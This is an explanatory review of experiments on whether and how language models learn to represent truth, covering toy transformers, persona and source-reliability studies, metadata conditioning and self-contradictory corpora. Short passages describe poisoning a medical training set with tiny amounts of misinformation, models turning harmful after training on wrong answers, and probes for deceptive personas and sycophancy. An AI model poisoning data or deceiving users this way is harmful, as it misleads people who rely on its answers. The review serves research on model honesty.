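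Where the signal appears supports the same reading. In a one-layer network, the hidden state at the first attribute affects only the prediction of the next subject, which is random, so representing truth there has no benefit. With uniform attention, the theory still predicts a truth direction at that position. In the fully trained one-layer networks, this direction was almost absent, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.62 for every width and number of subjects. At the second subject, where representing truth helps, the AUC was usually around 0.9.

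Going from $\rho=0.999$ to $\rho=1$ removes the incentive, but it also removes every false claim from the corpus. Perhaps a network only needs to see some false claims to develop a representation of them. A corpus with a separate coin toss for each claim would settle this. It could contain just as many false claims, but the truth of the first claim would carry no information about the truth of the second. If trained attention still produced a truth direction, exposure to false claims would be sufficient. If it didn't, the correlation would be necessary. Ravfogel and colleagues report results only for perfectly correlated claims.

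Large models are between the two versions. Their attention is trainable, so they can learn to ignore earlier claims that don't help. But they also attend to earlier text for other reasons, such as tracking the topic or working out what a pronoun refers to, and may be unable to ignore it entirely. Some of their sensitivity to mismatches could then be a by-product, as with uniform attention. The small transformer's circuit is also unlikely to carry over unchanged, since Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in a large model they examined.

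### What the artificial corpus leaves out

"True" here means most frequent in the corpus, so the circuit only separates claims that match the most frequent answer from those that don't. If 99% of the passages about France named Lyon as its capital, the terms for "France Lyon" would cancel and four terms would remain for "France Paris".

The false attributes are also uniformly random, which suits the circuit well. Normalization multiplies every score in a hidden state by the same number, so it can make the model less sure of Tokyo but can't by itself move another city ahead of Tokyo. Lower confidence is the right response when the false answers are random. But if false passages always gave the capital of the next country in the alphabet, after a false claim about France the model should expect "Japan" to be followed by Amman, the capital of Jordan. That would require a second set of stored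 answers and a way to switch between the two sets. Real errors often follow patterns of this kind, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compares the effects of random and coherent errors.

The one-to-one match between subjects and attributes is less of a problem. Many people speak French, so "French" doesn't identify a single speaker, and the cancellation in the input entries would be incomplete. But each speaker's stored language still cancels against the language named in a correct claim, so true pairs would leave shorter vectors than false ones.

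The corpus also has only one relation, which is a more serious simplification. "France" is always paired with the same attribute, whereas in real text it might be followed by a capital, a currency or a language. To check a statement, a model would first have to retrieve the answer that fits the relation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proposes a theory of this retrieval, though not of the truth check itself. In the theory, a subject's embedding contains the answer for each relation as a separate component that a linear readout can extract. In pretrained language models, the corresponding signal was considerably weaker in the input embeddings than in the middle and late layers.

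The CounterFact experiments have the same limitation, since each network learned only one relation. They don't show whether a network trained on several relations would use one truth direction for all of them or a separate one for each. The probing results that prompted this research included directions that carried over between very different subjects. If each relation had its own direction, the toy model would explain why a probe can detect truth within one topic, but not why the same probe works on others.

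Finally, the two claims in a passage share a truth value by design, so one mismatch is almost conclusive evidence about the other claim. In real text, a false statement is only weak evidence about the next one, and a model would have to combine many clues. No direct replication of the toy model seems to have appeared by late 2026, but Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, studied how a transformer combines uncertain evidence about a hidden cause.

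The corpus consists of groups of three tokens in random order. One token stands for a cause with two possible values, and the other two stand for effects that each match the cause with a fixed probability. The tokens come in three sets, called contexts, in which the probability of a match is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. At 0.8, seeing one effect makes the corresponding value of the cause 80% likely. Two effects that agree raise this to 94%, and two that disagree bring it back to 50%. In one context, the researchers never trained the network to predict the cause from two effects, so it had to apply what it had learned from the other two contexts.

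Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 networks with only 4,051 parameters each. In cases left out of training, the networks' predictions were about ten times further from the exact probabilities than in other cases, on the usual measure, but still far better than a random baseline. The researchers found that attention combined the evidence from the tokens along one direction, and that the final normalization turned the result into an approximate probability. When they altered these internal representations, the predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

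This makes it more plausible that a transformer could accumulate weak evidence about whether a passage is truthful, and normalization again helps adjust confidence. However, the task is easier in one important respect, because each effect token always stands for the same value and the network can learn its meaning once. In factual text, whether "Paris" is evidence of a truthful passage depends on the subject that came before it, so the network has to check the pair against a stored fact.

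## Training experiments in which truth is tied to a source or a style

Ravfogel and colleagues trained their small transformer without cues such as source names, web addresses and spelling mistakes. Several groups have added such cues to training text to see what models learn from them. A model might adjust its predictions to a text's source without checking any claim. It might track truth by comparing claims with facts it has stored. Or it might learn how reliable a source is by comparing the source's claims with other text, and then rely on the source alone.

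### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models distinguish truth from falsehood by modelling who is speaking. They built on Jacob Andreas's argument that a language model can infer properties of whoever produced a text. In their account, text comes from agents, such as the BBC or the conspiracy site InfoWars, and agents come in groups called personas, whose members resemble one another:

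$$\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \lambda), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $\lambda$ describes the persona, $\theta$ an agent's beliefs and style, and $x$ the text.

The hypothesis is that models infer a persona from the context and continue the text accordingly, and that they can do so only because truthful agents share recognizable features. It assumes that no agent writes truthfully about everything, so a model needs these shared features to connect agents that are truthful about different things and form one representation of truth for all subjects. This would explain why a truth probe fitted on one subject often works on another, which the results from the small transformer could not explain.

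How far this account differs from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis depends on the shared features. Joshi and colleagues give formality and consistency with certain facts as examples. If the model recognizes the persona by its formality, a truth direction is really a style direction. But the two accounts are nearly the same if the model relies on consistency with facts, because it then has to check claims to recognize the persona. The paper defines truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept, so its experiments do not try to separate truth from expert opinion.

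### Truthfulness that carries over to other topics

To look for personas in a large model, Joshi and colleagues put the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and used an automated judge to label each answer as truthful or not. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from Alpaca's hidden states on the question, before it began to answer. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, peaked at about 65%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The score was no better than guessing on the instruction that preceded every question, and rose as the model processed more of the question.

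The answer didn't exist yet when the probe was applied, so the probe can't have been detecting whether it was true. Joshi and colleagues think it probably picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. Topic explains some of the result, since the probe did better on economics than on stereotypes, but it still did better than guessing in five of the six largest categories. This is evidence that the model represents something about the context that predicts its own truthfulness, but not that it checks claims.

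In the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained Alpaca further on 80% of the questions, with either truthful or untruthful answers, and tested it on the other 164. The facts in the two sets were unrelated, so learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, doesn't help with a question about whether one day's weather reflects the climate. As controls, they also trained it on two ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

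| Further training | TruthfulQA, automated judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| Truthful answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| Untruthful answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| MS MARCO | 38 | 21 | 49 |

Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four fifths, and truthfulness also improved on categories that the researchers left out of training. Such quick learning suggests that training selected a behaviour the model already had.

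But that behaviour could be quite shallow. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may have learned to contradict the question. The last column of the table is a better test because it uses a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions. Truthful training raised the score on these questions by only five points, with a margin of error of about ten points on each figure, while untruthful training clearly lowered it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new questions than that truthfulness does.

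### Agents who disagree about arithmetic

Alpaca's training text is too varied to show where a persona comes from, so Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on equations. Each operator had two possible readings, such as addition and subtraction, so that applying it to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. The researchers picked one reading at random and called it true. Each equation began with the name of the agent that produced it. Truthful agents used the true reading at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20%.

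In one experiment, agents A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only three. When A and B were truthful about everything and C about nothing, the model extended the other agents' behavior to the fourth operator. It predicted the true reading for G, which had been truthful about the other three, and the false reading for D, which had not. In a second corpus, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model then tended to predict the false reading even for G. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the agent most similar to G, which used the false reading of the fourth operator.

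This shows that a model can group sources and generalize from the group. But the researchers assigned the label "true" at random, and giving it to the other reading would not change the model's training data. The model learned which agents agree with one another, which is source tracking.

Representing the persona also doesn't lower the best achievable loss. The agent's name and the operator together determine how often each reading occurs, so once a model has learned those frequencies, the persona adds no information. Training can't have directly rewarded the predictions for G and the fourth operator either, because that combination never appeared. The grouping must come from how the network generalizes, perhaps because treating similar agents alike takes fewer parameters than storing every combination separately. In ordinary text, a model often has to infer who is speaking, so representing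 a persona could lower the loss there. Joshi and colleagues list the explicit names as a limitation.

They also tested whether the model computed one answer or both. Probes on the hidden state at the equals sign recovered the true answer with at least 92% accuracy and the false answer with at least 79%, whichever agent the equation named. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48% and 25%. The model seems to compute both answers and then output the one that suits the agent. A model that correctly predicts a mistaken writer can therefore still represent the right answer. Computing both was especially useful in this corpus, because even truthful agents sometimes used the false reading, so good predictions had to allow for both.

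Joshi and colleagues conclude only that models can group truthful agents by some features. They say that without knowing what those features are, and whether they are spurious, it is hard to conclude that models have robustly learned what truth is.

### Learning which source to rely on

During training, a model can learn to associate an arbitrary label with how reliable the text is. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2024) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a pretrained model, in two stages. The first stage contained definitions linking an alias to a name, and separate documents with questions and answers about the alias. For example, a definition might link "xyz" to Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" would be "Queen".

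Every definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did, so an alias might be defined as Socrates but described in the answers as having lived in the UK. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those introduced with the reliable tag.

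The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. The training loss was almost the same for definitions with either tag, so the model had learned to predict both kinds about equally well, but it used one kind more when answering questions. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so it must have come from what the model learned in the first.

Since the tags had no prior meaning, the model could learn their reliability only by comparing definitions with answers, using what it already knew about people like Socrates. It therefore learned to track sources by their truth, or at least by their agreement with the other documents. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, as expected if it depends on knowing the relevant facts. It also appeared weakly in a much smaller model trained from scratch on an artificial number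 task that supplied all the facts the model needed.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition agreed with the answers. When the tags were uninformative, the model relied more on definitions that agreed with the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they outweighed this agreement, and the model relied more on wrong definitions with the good tag than on right definitions with the bad one. A model that has learned which sources are reliable may therefore rely too much on those sources when they are wrong.

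The researchers looked for the cause in the gradients, the directions in which training changes the model's parameters. After the first stage, the gradient for a new definition with the reliable tag was better aligned with the gradients for questions about the same alias, so learning the definition also helped the model answer those questions. In the standard set-up, linear probes could not recover from a question's hidden states which tag had introduced the alias. The source's reputation therefore seems to have affected how the model learned a fact without leaving a trace that these probes could detect. If pretraining works the same way, a probe that finds no trace of a source doesn't show that the source had no influence.

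One result doesn't fit, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain it. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag, though it still did better with the reliable tag than with the unreliable one. The researchers also note that all their datasets are artificial.

### Newspapers, novels and bad spelling

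A model can also come to treat some styles as more reliable than others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. They wrote the two versions in different styles, with five wordings of each, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all of them. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the facts from one style than to those from the other.

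| Styles compared | Share of facts on which the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The model only moderately favoured formal and correctly spelled text. It still favoured the newspaper version when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so simple resemblance between training and test sentences does not explain the result. The preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger Pythia models, and two Chinese models also showed it in Chinese.

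A simpler possible explanation is that a novelist's roundabout way of giving a birth date is harder to learn from. The model also learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific styles when there was no conflict. Li and colleagues favour the explanation that models learn which features mark text that agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added more biographies, in a neutral style, that supported one version or the other for some of the people. They then measured the model's preferences on other people, who had no such support.

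The preference for newspapers disappeared when the neutral biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed when they supported the novels nine times out of ten. If the preference came only from clearer wording, evidence about other people should not have changed it. The method also worked with made-up newspaper names, and even with issues of one publication that differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000, so the model could learn a fairly abstract cue to reliability.

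The model again learned to track sources through agreement, this time using style instead of a tag. Agreement had even less to do with truth here, because the people were invented and the model had no facts about them to check, so it preferred whichever version had more copies. On the open web, a widely copied misconception could lead a model to favour the sources that repeat it. Li and colleagues did not test their explanation during pretraining, so it remains a plausible account of the original preference for newspapers.

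### Source labels in pretraining

A model can benefit from recognizing a source for reasons unrelated to truth. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of information they stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest came from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared. This rare material reduced the amount the model stored about the repeated people by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token in front of every biography of a repeated person, the amount fell by only a factor of two.

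The model had learned which label marked text worth memorizing. Both kinds of biography were random inventions, neither truer than the other, but they differed in how often their facts came up again. The model was therefore tracking the source without tracking truth. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that adding a web domain such as wikipedia.org to real training documents would have a similar benefit.

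Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this at a realistic scale. They put each document's domain before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. It scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text, but a gap of that size could easily be chance on a test of this length.

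The labels also influenced the answers. On a test of commonsense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. The model may have learned that the trivia site is more accurate, but the site's address could also have helped it recognize that quiz-style text should follow.

Gao and colleagues also replaced every domain with a random string. The model did just as well, so the benefit came from marking which documents belonged together. They suggest that models might use such labels to favour useful sources, or might organize the corpus better without learning anything about quality. The experiment doesn't decide between these explanations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random tags to show that a model can learn the reliability of a meaningless label, but their result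 doesn't show that Gao and colleagues' model did so.

Later studies tried labels that describe quality directly. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that full web addresses sped up pretraining, while broad topics and a quality score with only a few levels did not. They could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because their data, models and tests were different. Mixing documents with and without addresses throughout training helped only on tests that put several examples in the prompt.

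Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then found that a quality score could help after all if it was about ten times finer. Models trained with full addresses or with the finer score needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. However, the score is another language model's judgement of educational value, and a badly written page can be accurate. Full addresses often end in a short summary of the page, and the researchers attribute some of the faster fall in loss to the model copying words from the address. Lower loss with a source label therefore does not always mean that the model has learned anything about the source.

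Models can also recognize sources without labels. In the same study, probes used the hidden state after at most 100 tokens of an article to identify which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written it, and in the later layers they made no errors on the test articles. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear ones, and they may have relied partly on the writers' favourite subjects. Still, the result suggests that information about the source is often available early in a document, before the model has processed many claims it could check.

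### When a label replaces inference

If truth doesn't help predict a text once its source is known, labelling the source should weaken a model's incentive to work out reliability from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran a closely related experiment in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, with a hidden grammar in place of a source's reliability. Five two-way choices determined which of 32 grammars produced each artificial sequence. In some training corpora, half of the sequences began with labels that revealed one, three or all five choices, and the other half had blank labels.

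Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the grammar when the labels were missing. After five tokens, probes of models that had seen three or five choices labelled did no better than guessing, while probes of a model trained without labels did better. Given the first five tokens of a sequence, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% and 0% for the models that had seen three and five choices labelled. With 25 tokens, the difference disappeared, and all of these models were right more than 80% of the time.

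A model that can often read a hidden cause from a label may not learn to infer it from weak evidence. This is more surprising because half of the training sequences had blank labels, and inferring the grammar would still have lowered the loss on those. But the average loss on unlabelled sequences was about the same for all the models, presumably because the first few tokens contribute little to it. A model can therefore reach a similar average loss without learning the kind of inference that a truth check requires.

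The analogy is imperfect because a grammar affects every token, while a source's reliability affects only some. Repeating the experiment with truthful and untruthful sources would show whether labels also make models less likely to check claims.

### Personas in chat assistants

The persona hypothesis has since become a broader account of how chat assistants behave. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, because predicting what people write requires modelling their beliefs and aims. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that response.

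The persona account fits the results with Alpaca, since a person who rejects one superstition is more likely to reject another. It also fits a finding that Marks and colleagues discuss, in which models trained to give incorrect medical answers behave harmfully in unrelated situations. In their explanation, the wrong answers make a malicious or sarcastic character more likely. For that to work, the model must in some way distinguish wrong medical answers from right ones. Truth is then one of the clues from which the model infers the persona, so the persona account relies on some sensitivity to truth and can't entirely replace an explanation based on it.

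Some of the evidence for the account comes from models' internal representations. For instance, a direction in hidden-state space that marks how strongly a chat model is acting as the Assistant also exists in the corresponding pretrained model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may find representations left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account. The evidence also concerns character in general, so it does not settle whether a pretrained model recognizes an honest writer by whether the claims are true or by how they are written.

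Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the hidden states for each character into one vector, and the direction along which these vectors varied most separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. They then trained probes on only the three main directions of variation. For most pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset, these probes detected deception better than probes trained on the whole hidden state. The method also helped detect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and a larger Llama model gave broadly similar results.

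The model evidently represents something about the role it is playing that is shared across situations. Mahadik and Skapars caution that the groupings they found may be artefacts of how they built the directions. There is also reason to doubt that the directions represent truth, because the questions used to build the deception directions focused on what a speaker leaves out, and a spin doctor can mislead people by omission without saying anything false.

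## Training experiments on corpora that contradict themselves

The models that favoured newspapers over novels could rely on writing style, and those that learned from tagged definitions could use the tags. A stricter test removes such cues and makes the competing statements equally common, so any remaining preference for the correct ones must come from their content.

Models show no such preference when the facts are arbitrary. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) invented 2,000 people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that contradicted the first about a university or an employer. After further training on these biographies, four pretrained models gave the two versions almost equal probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL. The version a model ranked higher often changed with the wording of the prompt. For 49% to 69% of the people, depending on the model,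 each version was the top answer to at least one of five wordings.

Nothing else in that corpus depends on where an invented person studied, so neither version helps predict other text. In mathematics, by contrast, a few rules determine the right answers to thousands of problems.

### Why scattered errors cost more to encode

Krestnikov (2026) proposed in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* that models favour right answers when the wrong ones are harder to compress. The revised version, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, uses a better measurement and withdraws three of the original claims.

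The proposal rests on a link between prediction and compression. A coding scheme can store each token in about as many bits as the model's loss on it, so the total loss on a text is roughly the size of the compressed file. Decompressing the file also requires the model, so the total length includes both the model's description and the file. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that makes this total smallest.

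Suppose a text contains 1,000 wrong multiplications. If they all follow the rule $a \times b = a \times (b-1)$, so that 7 × 8 becomes 49, a compressed file can store the rule once, and every wrong answer can be calculated from it and the problem. If each wrong answer is instead one of eight equally likely slips, the file needs three more bits per answer, or 3,000 bits in total. Right answers need only the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Krestnikov therefore expected models to favour right answers over random errors, but not over errors that all follow one rule, which he calls coherent.

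However, even if random errors are hard to encode, favouring right answers doesn't lower the loss. When a problem appears once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, the loss is lowest if the model gives each half the probability, whether the wrong solution came from a rule or a random error. If a model gives the right solution more than half, that preference must come from how a network of limited size learns.

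### Each problem once right and once wrong

Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In the main corpus, every problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one, in the same format and with no source attached.

For example, $3(2x+5)-4x$ simplifies to $2x+15$. A random error is a slip at one step, which might give $2x+11$. A coherent error applies the same wrong rule to every problem of its type, such as $a(b+c)=ab+c$, which gives $2x+5$ here. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on these texts. They had 3.5 to 86 million parameters and processed text one character at a time.

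### Why comparing two answers misleads

The first version of the paper relied on pair accuracy, which is how often the model gives a problem's right solution a higher probability than a wrong one. In that version's original test, with half of the solutions wrong, pair accuracy was 83.1% for random errors and close to 50% for coherent ones.

A model that only copied frequencies would produce the same contrast. Suppose half of the solutions are right and the rest are split evenly among eight random errors, so that each error appears in about 6% of solutions. The model would then give the right answer a higher probability than any single error, even though it gives the errors combined the same probability as the right answer. With a coherent error, the same wrong answer appears every time, so it is as common as the right one.

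The revised version adds up the probabilities of all the errors that the generator could have made. If $r$ is the right answer and $w_1$ to $w_k$ are the possible errors, the right answer's share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(r)}{p(r)+p(w_1)+\dots+p(w_k)}$$

For a model that copies frequencies, the share is 50% however many errors there are. The table compares the two measures for hypothetical models with eight possible errors.

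| Model | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Pair accuracy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies frequencies | 50% | 6.25% | 100% | 50% |
| Usually expects an error | 20% | 10% | 100% | 20% |

The second model expects an error four times out of five and still wins every comparison.

One of the withdrawn claims, that models reject a false system more strongly the longer its description is, depended on this flaw. Krestnikov had varied the number of false rules in the corpus, assigning them to problems at random. Going from one rule to ten raised pair accuracy from 46.6% to 88.3%, but the right answer's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Pair accuracy had risen because the extra rules divided the probability of error among more wrong answers.

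Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the preference appears at every model size and that coherent errors push models below chance. The below-chance result arose because the coherent wrong solutions were slightly shorter than the right ones.

### A small preference against random errors

The table shows the results on the main corpus and on a second one, in which the right and wrong solutions belong to different problems.

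| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors, main corpus | Share, random errors, main corpus | Share, random errors, second corpus | Share, coherent errors, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

At 86 million parameters, models assign about 59% of the probability to the right answer on both corpora. The smaller models show no preference for it on the main corpus, although their pair accuracy is high.

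Their low shares don't mean they prefer errors, because a model that can't do the arithmetic also spreads its probability over wrong answers. As a check, Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The measure could therefore hide a small model's weak preference for correct answers.

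The preference for the right answer at 86 million parameters makes the model's predictions slightly worse, so lowering loss gives the model no incentive to have it. If a model gave the right answer 59% of the probability on a corpus where that answer appears half the time, its average loss would be 0.024 bits higher than if it gave 50%.

It may also be smaller than it looks, because the share leaves out errors that the generator never makes. A model could give 50% to the right answer, 35% to errors the generator can make and 15% to other wrong answers, and its share would be 59% without any preference. An 86-million-parameter model trained without errors puts little probability on wrong answers, but Krestnikov acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

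For coherent errors, the share stayed close to 50% at every size once Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. This held on both corpora and in a different type of transformer with 418 million parameters. The models did not favour the true rule over a false one that was applied consistently.

Krestnikov found one exception in a separate experiment, which varied how many constants a false rule had to store, from 1 to 64. With a single constant, the rule was as simple as the other coherent errors, yet the right answer's share was above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. Right and wrong solutions were almost exactly the same length, so length can't explain this. Nobody has identified which property of the rule made the difference. With more constants, the share at 86 million parameters fell to between 51% and 53%, which is further evidence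 against the claim that longer false descriptions strengthen the preference for the right answer.

A model might also favour truth over a coherent false rule if other parts of the text contradict that rule. Krestnikov extended the coherent problems with checking steps that tied their answers to other kinds of mathematics. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. This fits the idea that truth gains an advantage from its connections to other subjects, but Krestnikov did not measure the share in this experiment, so the size of any real preference is unknown.

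### Errors that a model can predict

Predictability might determine the preference if description length doesn't. To test this, Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors fixed and varied the rule that determined which one appeared. In the version that was easiest to learn, each wrong product was the right one plus one of ten offsets. The last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset, so a model could learn which error to expect. Other versions used two or three digits, which made the rule harder to learn, or the sum of all the numbers, which no model learned.

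These models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, and Krestnikov tested them on new problems of equal solution length.

| How the corpus chose its errors | Right answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By the sum of all the numbers | 53.2–56.1% |
| By three digits | 47.6–48.8% |
| By two digits | 48.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one rule for every problem | 49.3–50.7% |

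The right answer did best when the model couldn't predict the error, and worst when a single digit gave it away. The versions with one, two and three digits used the same list of offsets, so the amount of false material to store was the same. (The version with the sum drew on a longer list, which makes it a less exact comparison.)

The model with 474 million parameters gave the right answer roughly 43% of the probability, the error that the digit pointed to 24%, and the other possible errors 32%. A model that had fully learned the pattern would have given the first two 50% each and the rest nothing. These figures don't suggest a preference for falsehood, because the right answer was still more probable than the error that the digit pointed to, and much of the missing probability went to errors that the corpus would never have used for that problem.

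Krestnikov could not determine whether the models had moved towards the false system or had become less sure of the right answer. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may have differed in how well they had learned to multiply. The experiment shows that the right answer loses its small advantage when the wrong answers follow a learnable pattern, but it does not show that models prefer a learnable falsehood to the truth.

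### When errors outnumber right answers

Frequency had a much larger effect than any of these differences. When coherent wrong solutions made up 60% of the corpus, the smallest models preferred them in 72% of pairs, and when they made up 80% of the corpus, this rose to 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer.

Random errors need a larger majority to have the same effect. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora in which each right solution competed with one, two or four random errors. If the models had copied these frequencies, the right answer's shares would have been 50%, 33% and 20%, but they were 56%, 45% and 36%. The right answer exceeded its frequency in all three cases because the errors were inconsistent with one another.

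Disagreement among sources can make a model's answers more accurate than the sources themselves, without any preference for truth. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts who each made independent mistakes about an invented world. With 100 experts who were right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly if it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

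The model had learned roughly how often each answer occurred, and the right answer was the most frequent because the mistakes were spread over many alternatives. This effect inflates pair accuracy, but it helps when a model has to choose one answer. It fails when people make the same mistake. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, and that a model can then do better only if experts write more about the subjects they know.

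Training on a repeated falsehood can also make a model lose a fact it has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on texts of varied style and format about 52 well-known facts. Each fact was paired with one plausible false alternative, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

| False share of the new texts | Questions answered with the falsehood |
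|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | 55–64% |

The share of answers that matched neither version stayed about the same, so the falsehoods mostly replaced right answers instead of making the models uncertain. The right answers had appeared many times in the models' original pretraining, so this doesn't test what happens when both versions are equally frequent. The result does show that a true fact's connections to the rest of a real corpus don't protect it from enough direct repetition of a falsehood. However, the new texts dealt only with these facts, so the models had little else to learn from them.

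Falsehoods can affect a model even when they are a tiny part of its training corpus. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a training dataset. Harmful completions became 4.8% more common, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A claim that is rare in a corpus may still be common among the sentences about one drug or treatment, and those sentences determine what the model predicts about it.

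### Swapped names in Wikipedia

A model can calculate the answers to mathematical problems, but it can't calculate most facts. To see whether the results extend to ordinary text, Krestnikov replaced the names, dates and numbers in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, each item had the same replacement throughout. Altering only half the paragraphs left conflicting versions in the same corpus, whereas altering all of them would only have renamed things.

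When the replacements were consistent, the models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter the replacements out. When the replacements were random, the models preferred the original in about 70% of pairs. This does not show a preference for truth, because a model that copied frequencies would have preferred the original nearly every time. A typical paragraph had eight replaced items, each with many possible replacements, so any particular false paragraph was extremely improbable.

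Krestnikov could not add up the probabilities of all the false paragraphs, so he tried paragraphs with a single replaced item, which had about 2,800 possible false versions on average. Even a model trained only on unaltered paragraphs gave the correct version just 5.6% of the total probability, because the small probabilities of so many alternatives added up. The measure that works for mathematics is therefore uninformative about random errors in natural text. For coherent replacements, the correct version's share was 52.4%, but this was measured on only 25 problems of equal length and is compatible with no preference.

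The preference against random errors is thus limited to one family of mathematical corpora. It may also depend on the type of network. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters had a share of 51.2%, compared with 56.8% for a Qwen3-style model of almost the same size. Krestnikov trained the largest models, which had about three billion parameters, for less than one full pass through the data and from only two random starting points. Larger models trained on varied text have more ways to detect conflicts between a false system and other things they have learned, so their behaviour could differ in either direction.

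### A preferred answer is not a truth representation

All these experiments measure which answers a model is more likely to produce. A model may represent the right answer regardless of which answer it outputs, as in the experiment with arithmetic-writing agents. Krestnikov did not use probes, so his results don't show whether his models had a truth direction.

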